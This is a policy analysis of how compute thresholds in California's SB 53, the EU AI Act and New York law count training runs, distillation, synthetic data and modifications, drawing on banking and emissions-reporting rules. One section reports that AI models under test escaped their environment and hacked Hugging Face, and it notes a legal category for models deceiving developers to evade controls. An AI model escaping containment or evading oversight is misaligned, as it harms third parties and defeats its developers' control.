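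| Unit | What the developer adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The largest single run | 8 × 10^25 |
| Model | The original run, the later run and the fine-tuning of one version | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Family | Everything that builds on the original run | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Period | All training during the year | 1.9 × 10^26 |

A threshold applied to each training run separately misses training that has been split into several runs. A run is also hard to define, since developers pause training to repair faults, change the data or add chips, and there is no technical difference between a long pause and the end of a run. However, the rule is simple, and it seldom overstates how much compute a model received.

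Counting by model means adding up the compute from every run that shaped the model's parameters. This catches a training effort split into several runs, but it misses compute that reaches the model by another route, such as training data that a stronger model wrote. Routine maintenance can also push a model over a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and refreshes it with another 1 × 10^25 every six months, the fifth update, after two and a half years, takes the total over 10^26. A competitor that trains a new model from scratch each year with 9 × 10^25 never crosses the threshold, although its newest model may well be more capable.

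**Family.** The European lifecycle rule comes close to counting compute by model family, because it treats a provider's later development as part of one model. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses 1 × 10^24 to fine-tune each of three versions, including one for coding and one for medicine. Each version took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and the whole family took 1.1 × 10^25. The lifecycle rule supports the higher figure. The Commission's general rule, that providers count compute which contributed to a model's capabilities, supports the lower one, because fine-tuning the coding version did nothing for the medical one. The lower figure seems fairer as long as the versions stay separate, since nobody can use a model that benefited from all the compute. If the provider merged the three, it would have to count the compute used for all of them.

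A yearly total for each company is harder to lower by relabeling runs, and it includes abandoned work. But it measures a company's overall activity, so a company that trained thirty small models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would reach 1.2 × 10^26 without building anything near the frontier. If the total covers a calendar year, a developer could also keep it below 10^26 by doing the original run in December and the later run in January. A rolling twelve-month total would catch this, but not runs more than twelve months apart.

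Abandoned runs and experiments are the hardest to classify. The Commission excludes compute that only gave staff knowledge, which will often cover an abandoned run. If the provider later starts training from the abandoned run's saved parameters, that run's compute does count. SB 53 does not mention abandoned runs, though its list of what the total "shall include" seems to be a minimum rather than a complete list. If a run contributed no parameters to the finished model, the developer probably did not use its compute to train that model.

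If failed runs and experiments count toward a model's training compute, two identical models could have different totals because one developer needed three attempts. But experiments also help developers find better methods, which benefit the finished model, and that is a reason to count them. For a law concerned with what a particular model can do, excluding them seems right, provided that the developer keeps records showing which saved parameters each run started from. Without those records, a regulator would have to trust the developer's claim that the final model wasn't built from an excluded run.

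### What bank rules do about split deposits

American banks have to report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000, and some customers try to avoid this by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the term "compute structuring" for developers splitting or altering computing jobs to avoid regulation, and compares it with the practice in banking.

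Under the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions across its American branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule applies whatever the customer's reasons, and deposits on other days don't count toward the total.

In 1986 Congress dealt with deposits split across several days by banning structuring itself. According to govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the ban applies to anyone who splits transactions for the purpose of evading the reporting rules, or helps someone else do so, and the penalty is up to five years in prison. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance for bank examiners, explains that the deposits can be of any size, at any number of banks and on any number of days. But it warns against assuming that a customer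 who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. The bank has to look at the account's history and the nature of the transactions.

Banks also watch for structuring below the reporting threshold. *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, explains that a bank must file a suspicious activity report if it suspects structuring and the transactions total at least $5,000. This applies even when the deposits fall on different days and the bank does not have to add them together for the ordinary report.

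The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets a broader rule for businesses other than banks, which must report cash installments together if they belong to the same transaction or to related ones. A car dealer, for example, must add a second cash payment for a car to the first even if it arrives a week later.

The installment rule is the best template for compute rules because a later training run on a model starts from the parameters that an earlier run produced. A compute rule can therefore add the runs together however far apart they are, without anyone having to prove why the developer stopped between them. Cash deposits may be unrelated, so banks add them mechanically for only one day, and the law relies on intent after that. SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines already add training runs together for a single developer.

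The European Commission's lifecycle rule is still only guidance, a weakness that American financial regulators have already had to fix in their own rules. Banks and brokers once had to add up same-day transactions because of an instruction on the reporting form. The Treasury then wrote the requirement into the regulations, according to a notice from FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Moving the Commission's rule into binding law would settle whether training after release counts.

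A ban based on purpose would help where runs have no parameters in common, or where a developer exploits a percentage test like the 15% proposal. Current rules define training compute without regard to why a developer divided its work. Proving purpose would be difficult, since developers have many ordinary reasons to train a model again, such as new data or more chips. Training plans and chip reservations would be useful evidence, because a developer that reserved chips for both runs before the first began can hardly say the second was an afterthought. The ban would also have to leave alone a developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 to avoid regulation, because it has used less compute, which a threshold permits.

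Lawmakers could also borrow the lower reporting line. A developer that reached half the threshold could file a short notice with its total so far and any plans to continue, and the regulator could add later runs to that total. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests something similar for cloud companies, with warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold. Early notices would mean more paperwork for companies that may never cross the threshold, and the paperwork can grow if the thresholds aren't updated. The $10,000 threshold for cash dates from 1970, and Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July that members of Congress wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on banks.

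Compute rules are at a disadvantage to the banking system because an AI developer counts its own operations, whereas a bank counts its customer's deposits. The nearest equivalent to the bank is a cloud provider, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that if a developer splits its training among several providers, the providers must share information to see all of it.

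## Compute spent outside the counted training run

Even a rule that adds together every training run on a model can miss computation that made the model better. A developer may train a larger model to teach the first one, generate text for it to learn from, or train another model to grade its answers. A developer can also build on an earlier model to save compute, or let the finished model use more compute on each question.

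In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute several of these techniques can save. They took the estimates from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes, and they ask for better measurements.

### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict the word that actually came next in a passage. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to every possible next word. The student learns more from each passage because the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been reasonable.

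Epoch AI, writing with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, divides the compute behind a distilled model into training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce outputs. Most rules count only the student's training, which can be a small part of the total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Leading developers now use distillation routinely. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

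Producing the teacher's outputs can take more compute than training the student. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running a model takes about two. Suppose a teacher has ten times as many parameters as its student and processes all of the student's training text once. If the student has P parameters and the text has D tokens, producing the outputs takes 2 × 10P × D = 20PD operations and training the student takes 6PD, so the outputs take about 3.3 times as much compute as the training. If training the student took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, producing the outputs took another 1 × 10^25, and the total of 1.3 × 10^25 is above the European threshold. If the teacher processed only a tenth of the text, its outputs would add 1 × 10^24.

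In Europe, the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs counts toward the student's total, because Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation. It is less clear whether the teacher's own training counts. The European Commission's general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities is broad enough to include it, but the recital mentions only generating the data. The Commission's instruction to add the compute used to train earlier parameters may not cover it either, because a distilled student can start from fresh parameters. The California and New York laws mention neither the teacher nor its outputs, so a student trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is below their threshold even if its teacher took 2 × 10^26.

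Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. California's SB 53 partly covers this case, because training the teacher is enough to bring its developer under the law. But the developer would not owe a transparency report for the student, the model customers use.

### How much distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this way can cut training compute by up to about tenfold. Their examples include Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Another is MiniMA, which its developers distilled from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with 50 times less compute.

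These comparisons show how much less compute a student takes to train than its teacher, but the student may also be weaker. Measuring the saving requires comparing the student with a model that reached the same performance without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos plot such comparisons, in which the best distilled models matched the performance of ordinary ones with 60% less compute.

Researchers have found larger savings in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In one study, a new program that learned partly from already trained ones matched a program trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Another group reused earlier training to match an existing program with 10 to 15 times less compute, but the saving fell to between two and five times when the new program had to outperform the old one. For language models, a 2.5-fold saving is therefore better supported,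 and tenfold is closer to an upper limit.

The size of the saving matters because one proposal would build it into the law, lowering the threshold tenfold for models that developers make by reusing others, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. With a 2.5-fold saving, the equivalent American threshold would be 4 × 10^25. An alternative would regulate every student model whose teacher was above the threshold. That needs no estimate of the saving, but it would also cover a tiny phone model that learned from a very large one.

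### Synthetic data and reward models

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Epoch AI reports that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as the pre-training budget, a share it describes as unusually high. GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, generated the data. If a rule excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, a developer that generates it at phi-4's rate will have used 10^26 FLOP in total when its counted training reaches 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

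By the same operation counts, if every training token is synthetic and the model trains on each one once, generation takes r/3 times as much compute as training, where r is the generator's size divided by the new model's size. If only 40% of the tokens are synthetic and the generator is twice as large as the new model, generation adds about 27% to training compute. Discarding poor outputs raises this percentage, and training on each output several times lowers it.

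The European total includes the compute a provider uses to generate synthetic data privately, while the state laws do not mention synthetic data. A California developer could argue that generating data happens before the "original training run" and is not part of it.

Developers also use models to grade web pages and remove the bad ones from training data. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules. The Commission's general rule probably covers this work because the work improves the model's capabilities, but a provider would have to trace many small computing jobs to count the compute. A developer that downloads a public dataset written by someone else's model may have no way of knowing how much compute was used to produce it.

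A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. To build one, a developer generates many answers, marks which are better, and trains the reward model to predict the marks. OpenAI researchers credited a reward model with much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI objects that current rules ignore the compute spent on reward models. That seems right about American rules, which count reinforcement learning without mentioning reward models, but the Commission's general rule is broad enough to include that compute.

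The omitted compute may still be small at the frontier. Suppose a developer generates ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. That takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and training an equally large reward model on the answers takes about 6 × 10^21 more. The total is less than 0.01% of 10^26 FLOP, and the developer would need to do over a thousand times as much of this work to add 10%. Reward models therefore weaken compute thresholds mainly by making the counted compute more effective.

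### Enlarging an earlier model

Model expansion enlarges a small trained model by adding new parameters. The larger model retains some of what the small one learned, so it learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76% of training compute, depending on the technique.

The top of that range comes from an image model called DeiT-B. The same technique saved 39% on BERT-Base and 60% on GPT-Base, which are language models. Other techniques saved between 22% and about half. All of these models have a few hundred million parameters at most, and the percentages may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

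The European rule on reused parameters counts the compute spent on the small model. SB 53 probably does too, if the enlarged model is considered a modification of the small one. A developer could argue that it is a new model, but would gain little even if it won. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos show, excluding the small model would lower the total compute by only 1%. The enlarged model matched one trained from scratch while using about half as much compute overall, and almost all of that saving came from performing fewer operations.

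Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold instead of counting more compute. They suggest applying the American rules to expanded models starting at 5 × 10^25 operations, or at 2 × 10^25 if lawmakers want to allow for the 76% saving in compute.

### Computation at the time of use

A model can also give better answers if it uses more inference compute on each question. It can reason for longer before answering, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

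Pistillo and Villalobos start from a baseline for how much inference compute suits a model of a given size, which is about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline has about the same effect as 100 times more training compute. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

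The evidence that inference compute can substitute for training compute comes mostly from generating many answers and choosing among them. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many answers helped about as much as five times more training compute. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. Mathematics and coding probably benefit more than other tasks because a program can often check whether an answer is correct. Generating many answers helps much less when it is hard to tell good answers from bad ones.

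Pistillo and Villalobos recommend treating a model as over a training-compute threshold when its extra inference is equivalent to enough additional training compute to cross it. Under their estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a thousand times the baseline inference compute would count as a 10^26 model. They concede that extra inference is expensive, since the operator pays for it on every question, and that such a rule could cover hundreds of models.

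The rule would also be hard to apply before release. The amount of inference varies from one question to the next, and customers often choose it, so a model has no single figure. No current law counts inference after release toward training compute.

| Computation | How large it can be | European total for systemic risk | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | Many times the student's training | Uncertain | Not mentioned |
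| Running the teacher | About three times the student's training if the teacher is ten times larger | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data | About 25% of pre-training for phi-4 | Counted when private | Not mentioned |
| Reward models | No published totals, probably small | Probably counted | Reinforcement learning counts, but the laws do not mention reward models |
| Enlarging an earlier model | 1% for the small model in one experiment | Counted | Probably counted |
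| Inference after release | Varies with each use | Not counted | Not counted |

### Capable models below 10^26

Evidence since 2024 shows that even compute inside the official total can be a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a later OpenAI model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and 50% on difficult mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI believes that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Both claims about compute are inferences, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o or published its compute figures. Part of the gain also came from longer reasoning during use.

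The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero gives cleaner evidence. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth of the compute of its pre-training. The European rules and SB 53 count this kind of training in full, but they weight each operation the same as one in pre-training, so a small increase in the total can accompany a large increase in ability.

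In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If the figures follow SB 53's definition, the law requires no transparency report for most new models from a leading AI developer. Anthropic would still have its other duties under the law as long as it has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP.

McCandlish gave no totals or counting method, and didn't say whether the figures include post-training, generated data or any larger model that may have helped with training. The missing totals matter most, because a model counted at 9 × 10^25 would cross the threshold if the count had left out compute equal to just an eighth of that figure. A model counted at 2 × 10^25 would need five times as much compute to reach the threshold, and synthetic data at phi-4's rate could not make up the difference. It would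 take an omission as large as the compute used to train a teacher model or generate its outputs.

The statement is also hard to reconcile with the figure of about 10^27 FLOP for leading models, and with Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that Claude Opus 4 took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest Claude models of 2026 may be exceptions to "most", or the outside estimates may be too high or include stages that McCandlish left out.

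A wider count would close the accounting gap for a teacher model's outputs and for synthetic data, because somebody performed those operations to improve a particular model and has records of them. The European rules already include both, and the American rules could do the same.

The other reading is that developers now need fewer operations. If algorithms have kept doubling the effect of a training budget every nine months, they have improved about 17-fold since President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023. A model trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2026 would then match one that needed 10^26 when the order appeared. Omitting compute at phi-4's rate has a much smaller effect. Counting more of the compute would bring in models just below the threshold and some distilled ones, but it would still miss a strong model whose complete total is far below the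 threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering both cases by changing the threshold according to the technique. They draw on the idea of "adjusted compute", the amount that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. Nobody carried out that run, so a regulator has no record to check and must rely on an estimate. Estimates for distillation alone range from 2.5-fold to tenfold or more. Developers may also combine techniques, and Epoch AI points out that researchers do not know how the effects interact.

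Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to find capable models below the threshold. Epoch AI still sees compute as a useful first filter. It expected the strongest capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. McCandlish's statement weakens that assumption but does not refute it, because the statement gives no totals.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack

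In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these incidents triggered California's law, SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

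The law's definition of a reportable incident is a more likely obstacle than its compute threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers stolen or altered model parameters and loss of control over a model, but only when death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Published accounts of the hack describe a break-in at a company, with no deaths and no damage on that scale.

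The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the model's conduct shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state evidently did not think this escape from a test environment qualified, though such an escape might seem to.

A wider compute count would not have made the hack reportable. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the two models' training compute was the reason it wasn't, and OpenAI's request to lawmakers also suggests a different reason. Constantin reports that the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could break through another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The law already applies to developers from the start of training, so the change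 would mainly affect which incidents they must watch for and report.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier, broader SB 1047. The two bills have the same compute threshold and differ mainly in what they require of covered developers.

### What California's review recommended

Governor Newsom ordered a review on September 18, 2026. It covered mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside AI companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The state published the results on November 18.

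According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

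None of these headline recommendations changes how developers count compute. Testing during development would cover models like the two that escaped, and standards for all companies would make the threshold matter less if the legislature applied them literally. The recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature from January to put them into effect, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

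How to count compute is a matter for the California Department of Technology, whose first report on SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider. It should look for definitions that are simple to apply, let developers know early whether the law covers them, and allow outsiders to verify compliance with them.

These aims favor a narrow count. A developer can plan one large run in advance, and the run's chips and electricity use leave evidence outsiders can check. Synthetic data and teacher outputs come from many separate jobs, some of which may finish long before the main run begins. But in the earlier example, where the teacher is ten times the student's size, counting only the student's run would leave out more than three quarters of the compute, even without the teacher's training.

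## Dividing compute between companies

Several companies often contribute compute to the same model. One trains it and publishes the parameters, another continues the training on its own data, and both may rent their chips from a third. A threshold covers the finished model's total compute only if some company has to add these amounts together. The European lifecycle rule requires this when one provider does all the training, but a different test applies when another company continues the training.

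### The one-third rule

The AI Act puts duties on a model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company can create a new model by fine-tuning someone else's, but the Act has no test for when doing so makes the company a provider.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier, a company that further trains another company's model, becomes the provider of the modified version only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indication of such a change, so the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

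The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. The shortcut formula, six operations per parameter per token, makes this clear. If a model has P parameters, the share is:

(6 × P × new tokens) / (6 × P × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

Model size cancels out, so in ordinary training of a dense model, a modifier crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

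The denominator depends on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it does, the Commission uses the cumulative total, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. If not, it uses only the compute that directly updated the parameters. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP on updates and 2 × 10^24 on generating private data. The total is below 10^25, the level at which a model is presumed to have systemic risk, so the denominator is 6 × 10^24. A modifier becomes a provider at a third of that, or 2 × 10^24. Counting the data as well would raise the line to about 2.7 × 10^24, so the narrower count makes it easier for a modifier to become a provider.

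Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. The Commission expects them to estimate it if they can. If they can't, a fixed threshold replaces the fraction. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't.

The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary test. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP to modify an open model trained with 5 × 10^23. That is 10% of the original compute, so a company that knows the original figure does not become a provider, but one that cannot estimate it does. Companies that modify open models could fairly often be unable to estimate it. Below the systemic-risk threshold, providers of open models are exempt from supplying technical documentation, and they can release a model under an open license without revealing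 much about the training data, so a modifier would know the number of parameters but perhaps not the number of training tokens.

A modifier that becomes a provider must document its modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that both companies may have to comply, because the original provider keeps its own duties. Each documents its own work, so there is little duplication.

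If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks. Limiting these duties to the modification is difficult in practice because a safety test measures the whole model, although a company can describe its own training data separately.

### A chain of modifications

Suppose Company A trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Company B extends it with 0.9 × 10^25, and Company C then extends B's version with another 0.9 × 10^25. None of them works on another's behalf.

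B used 30% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider. C's share depends on which model counts as the "original". It is 30% of the compute used for A's model, or about 23% of the 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP used for the version C received. Both shares are below a third, so nobody becomes a new provider under the Commission's compute test.

| How the modification is measured | Line | Company B | Company C |
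|---|---|---|---|
| Against A's model | 1 × 10^25 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Against the model each company received | 1 × 10^25 for B, 1.3 × 10^25 for C | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Original compute unknown and impossible to estimate | 3.3 × 10^24 | Provider | Provider |
| All modifications added together (not in the guidelines) | 1 × 10^25 | Not a provider | Provider |

The model has now received 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but A's total is still 3 × 10^25 because A counts only its own work and work done on its behalf. Nobody has to report the other 1.8 × 10^25. If a single company had added all of it, that company would have used 60% of the original compute and become a provider.

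Small changes in the figures would alter this result. If C estimated A's compute at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead, which is 13% lower and well within the Commission's 30% tolerance, the line would fall to about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP and C would become a provider. B would also cross the line if it had used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data, assuming the cumulative count applies to the modification as well as to the original model.

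The Commission justifies the systemic-risk duties by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's risks. That argument also applies to two modifications that add up to 60%. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still call C a provider, but it would have to show that C's own work, and not B's, had changed the model significantly.

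The gap is worse for a model just below the systemic-risk threshold. If A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and B adds 2.6 × 10^24, B has added 32.5% of A's compute, which is too little to make it a provider. A counts only its own 8 × 10^24, and B never has to calculate a total. The total is 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold, but neither company has to notify the Commission. If B had added 3 × 10^24, it would have become a provider. It would then have had to include A's compute, because it started from A's parameters, and notify the Commission of a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

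### Why the line is so high

The main argument for a high threshold is that most modifiers are small and could not meet a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider, and links the limits on modifiers' duties to support for innovation. American lawmakers have made a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill would cover only a handful of companies and spare start-ups.

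This seems right for ordinary fine-tuning. A company that uses 1% as much compute as A did would spend about $200,000 on that compute, at the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used. Testing the result for catastrophic risks could easily cost more. The company also lacks A's training data, logs and the staff who built the model, so A is better placed to do the work. If every modifier had the same duties, the Commission would also receive thousands of nearly identical reports.

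B and C, by contrast, each spent about $6 million on compute, so protecting small firms doesn't require exempting them. A threshold set as a fraction of the original model's compute also gives the largest exemptions to companies that modify the largest models. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the European threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or about $70 million of compute at the same prices. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set the threshold for such a model at 3 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the original compute.

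Compute share can also be a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, for example, greatly improved the model's mathematics with only about a fifth of the compute used in pre-training. If another company had done that training, the company would have stayed below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still have cited the significant change in capabilities, but the company would have had little warning.

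The Commission expects that few modifications currently cross the threshold. It describes the rule as forward-looking and may change it as modifiers use more compute.

### Affiliates and the revenue test

California's SB 53 applies its $500 million revenue test to a developer "together with its affiliates", according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that are under common control with it. The compute test covers only what "the person has used, or intends to use", with no mention of affiliates.

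Suppose a parent company has two subsidiaries. One trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and passes the parameters to the other, which adds another 6 × 10^25. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but each subsidiary can argue that it used too little compute to be a frontier developer. The revenue test does not close this loophole, because it applies only to companies that are already frontier developers.

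California's law would probably cover the parent if it had planned both runs, because the law also applies to anyone who "initiated the training" and intended to use that much compute. The case for covering the parent is weaker if the second subsidiary decided on its own to continue the training.

New York's rule is clearer. The amendment that the New York State Assembly (2026) took up in January defines a "person" to include a joint venture and a group of persons acting in concert, so two subsidiaries working to a common plan could count as one developer. The May 2026 text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition. California's list of definitions does not include "person."

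It doesn't define "control" either, which matters for companies with large minority investors. For example, two technology firms with $10 billion in revenue each could own a new company equally. If neither owner has control, the new company has no revenue to count and avoids the heavier duties. A draft federal statute by Dean W. Ball would treat anyone who holds at least 25% of the voting interests as having control, so both owners would be affiliates.

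New York will also collect some of the ownership information that a regulator would need. Large developers must file a list of their owners, down to 5% stakes if the company is privately held, and update the filing when ownership of a frontier model changes. But companies below the revenue or compute threshold don't have to file, so the lists won't reveal compute that a group has split between small subsidiaries.

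### Contractors and joint ventures

Hiring a contractor does little to lower a company's compute total under EU rules. If a company has a model developed for it and places the model on the market, the Commission treats that company as the provider, and the contractor's compute counts toward the company's total. A contractor that develops a model on its own account and supplies it to customers in the EU is itself the provider. The two situations can look alike, so each company may try to argue that the other is the provider.

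In California, the client and the contractor could both be frontier developers, since one initiated the training and the other carried it out, so both might report the same compute. With a threshold, this only adds paperwork, because nobody adds up the reports of different developers. If the client divides the work between two contractors, the client still initiated all of it.

Training data from a contractor is harder to account for. The European count of private synthetic data includes discarded outputs, so if a contractor generates 100 examples and delivers the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The provider will have to get that total from the contractor, whose records it may never see. If the contractor publishes the data, nobody has to count the compute used to generate it.

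When a consortium develops a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, although the consortium itself may be the provider in some cases. Either way, one party is responsible for the whole model. New York gets a similar result by including joint ventures in its definition of a person. In California, two companies that each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations without forming a new company could make the same argument as the two subsidiaries.

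### Open weights and rented machines

The American state laws have no one-third rule, so their treatment of open models depends on how one reads the definitions. If a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25, SB 53 counts the original run and the developer's later changes together, which seems to make the result a frontier model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. But each company used less than 10^26 operations itself, so the law may not treat either one as a frontier developer.

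The Illinois text leaves out the clause about what the person has used. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model using compute that meets the definition, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has similar wording. This wording could close the gap by letting the state count the original run toward the modifier's compute. But a broad reading could also cover a small company that lightly fine-tunes an open model already over 10^26 operations. The more natural reading is that a company's own compute has to meet the definition, which would exclude the small company but leave the gap open.

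A company can also train a "student" model on the outputs of someone else's "teacher" model, which is called distillation. Recital 111 leaves open whether the student's provider must count the compute used to train the teacher, but the Commission's guidelines let the provider leave it out. The teacher's developer counts that compute toward the teacher. The student's provider still has to count the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs, unless those outputs are public. The guidelines also let providers leave out the compute used to train reward models.

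Training on rented machines raises fewer problems. The European and Californian definitions both assign the compute to whoever develops the model, regardless of who owns the chips. According to LegiPlex, an early draft of SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to adopt written policies for customers using enough compute to train a covered model. That would have given the state a second source of information, but the customer would still have been the developer. SB 53 doesn't place this requirement on cluster operators.

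Responsibility is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service and never receives the parameters. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control of the parameters may be an important factor. If the original provider keeps control of them, it may have to count the customer's fine-tuning as its own.

### Control and ownership in emissions reporting

Companies that report emissions have to divide shared operations in much the same way. The GHG Protocol offers three approaches, which the EPA lists as equity share, financial control and operational control. Under equity share, a company reports emissions in proportion to its ownership. Under either control approach, it reports all emissions from the operations it controls and none from the others. It must apply its chosen approach at every level of the organization, according to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's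 *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026).

The differences can be large. In an example from Deloitte's *Control Approach*, a company reports 100% of the emissions from a joint venture that it half owns but fully controls financially. For another venture, which it doesn't control, it reports 0% as its own and puts its share of the emissions in Scope 3, the category for emissions elsewhere in a company's value chain.

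Each company chooses its own approach, so two partners can choose differently. Suppose two companies each own half of a data center that emits 100,000 tonnes a year, and the second company controls it.

| First company's approach | Second company's approach | Reported by the first | Reported by the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | Equity share | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Control | Control | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
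| Equity share | Control | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Control | Equity share | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Both companies follow the standard in every row, but their reported total ranges from half to one and a half times the real emissions. This is a separate problem from two companies claiming the same clean electricity.

In February 2025, slides from the GHG Protocol (2025) recorded initial support in a working group for dropping the equity share option, although the group planned to reassess this. In November the GHG Protocol was still considering whether to keep all three approaches, drop some or require a single one.

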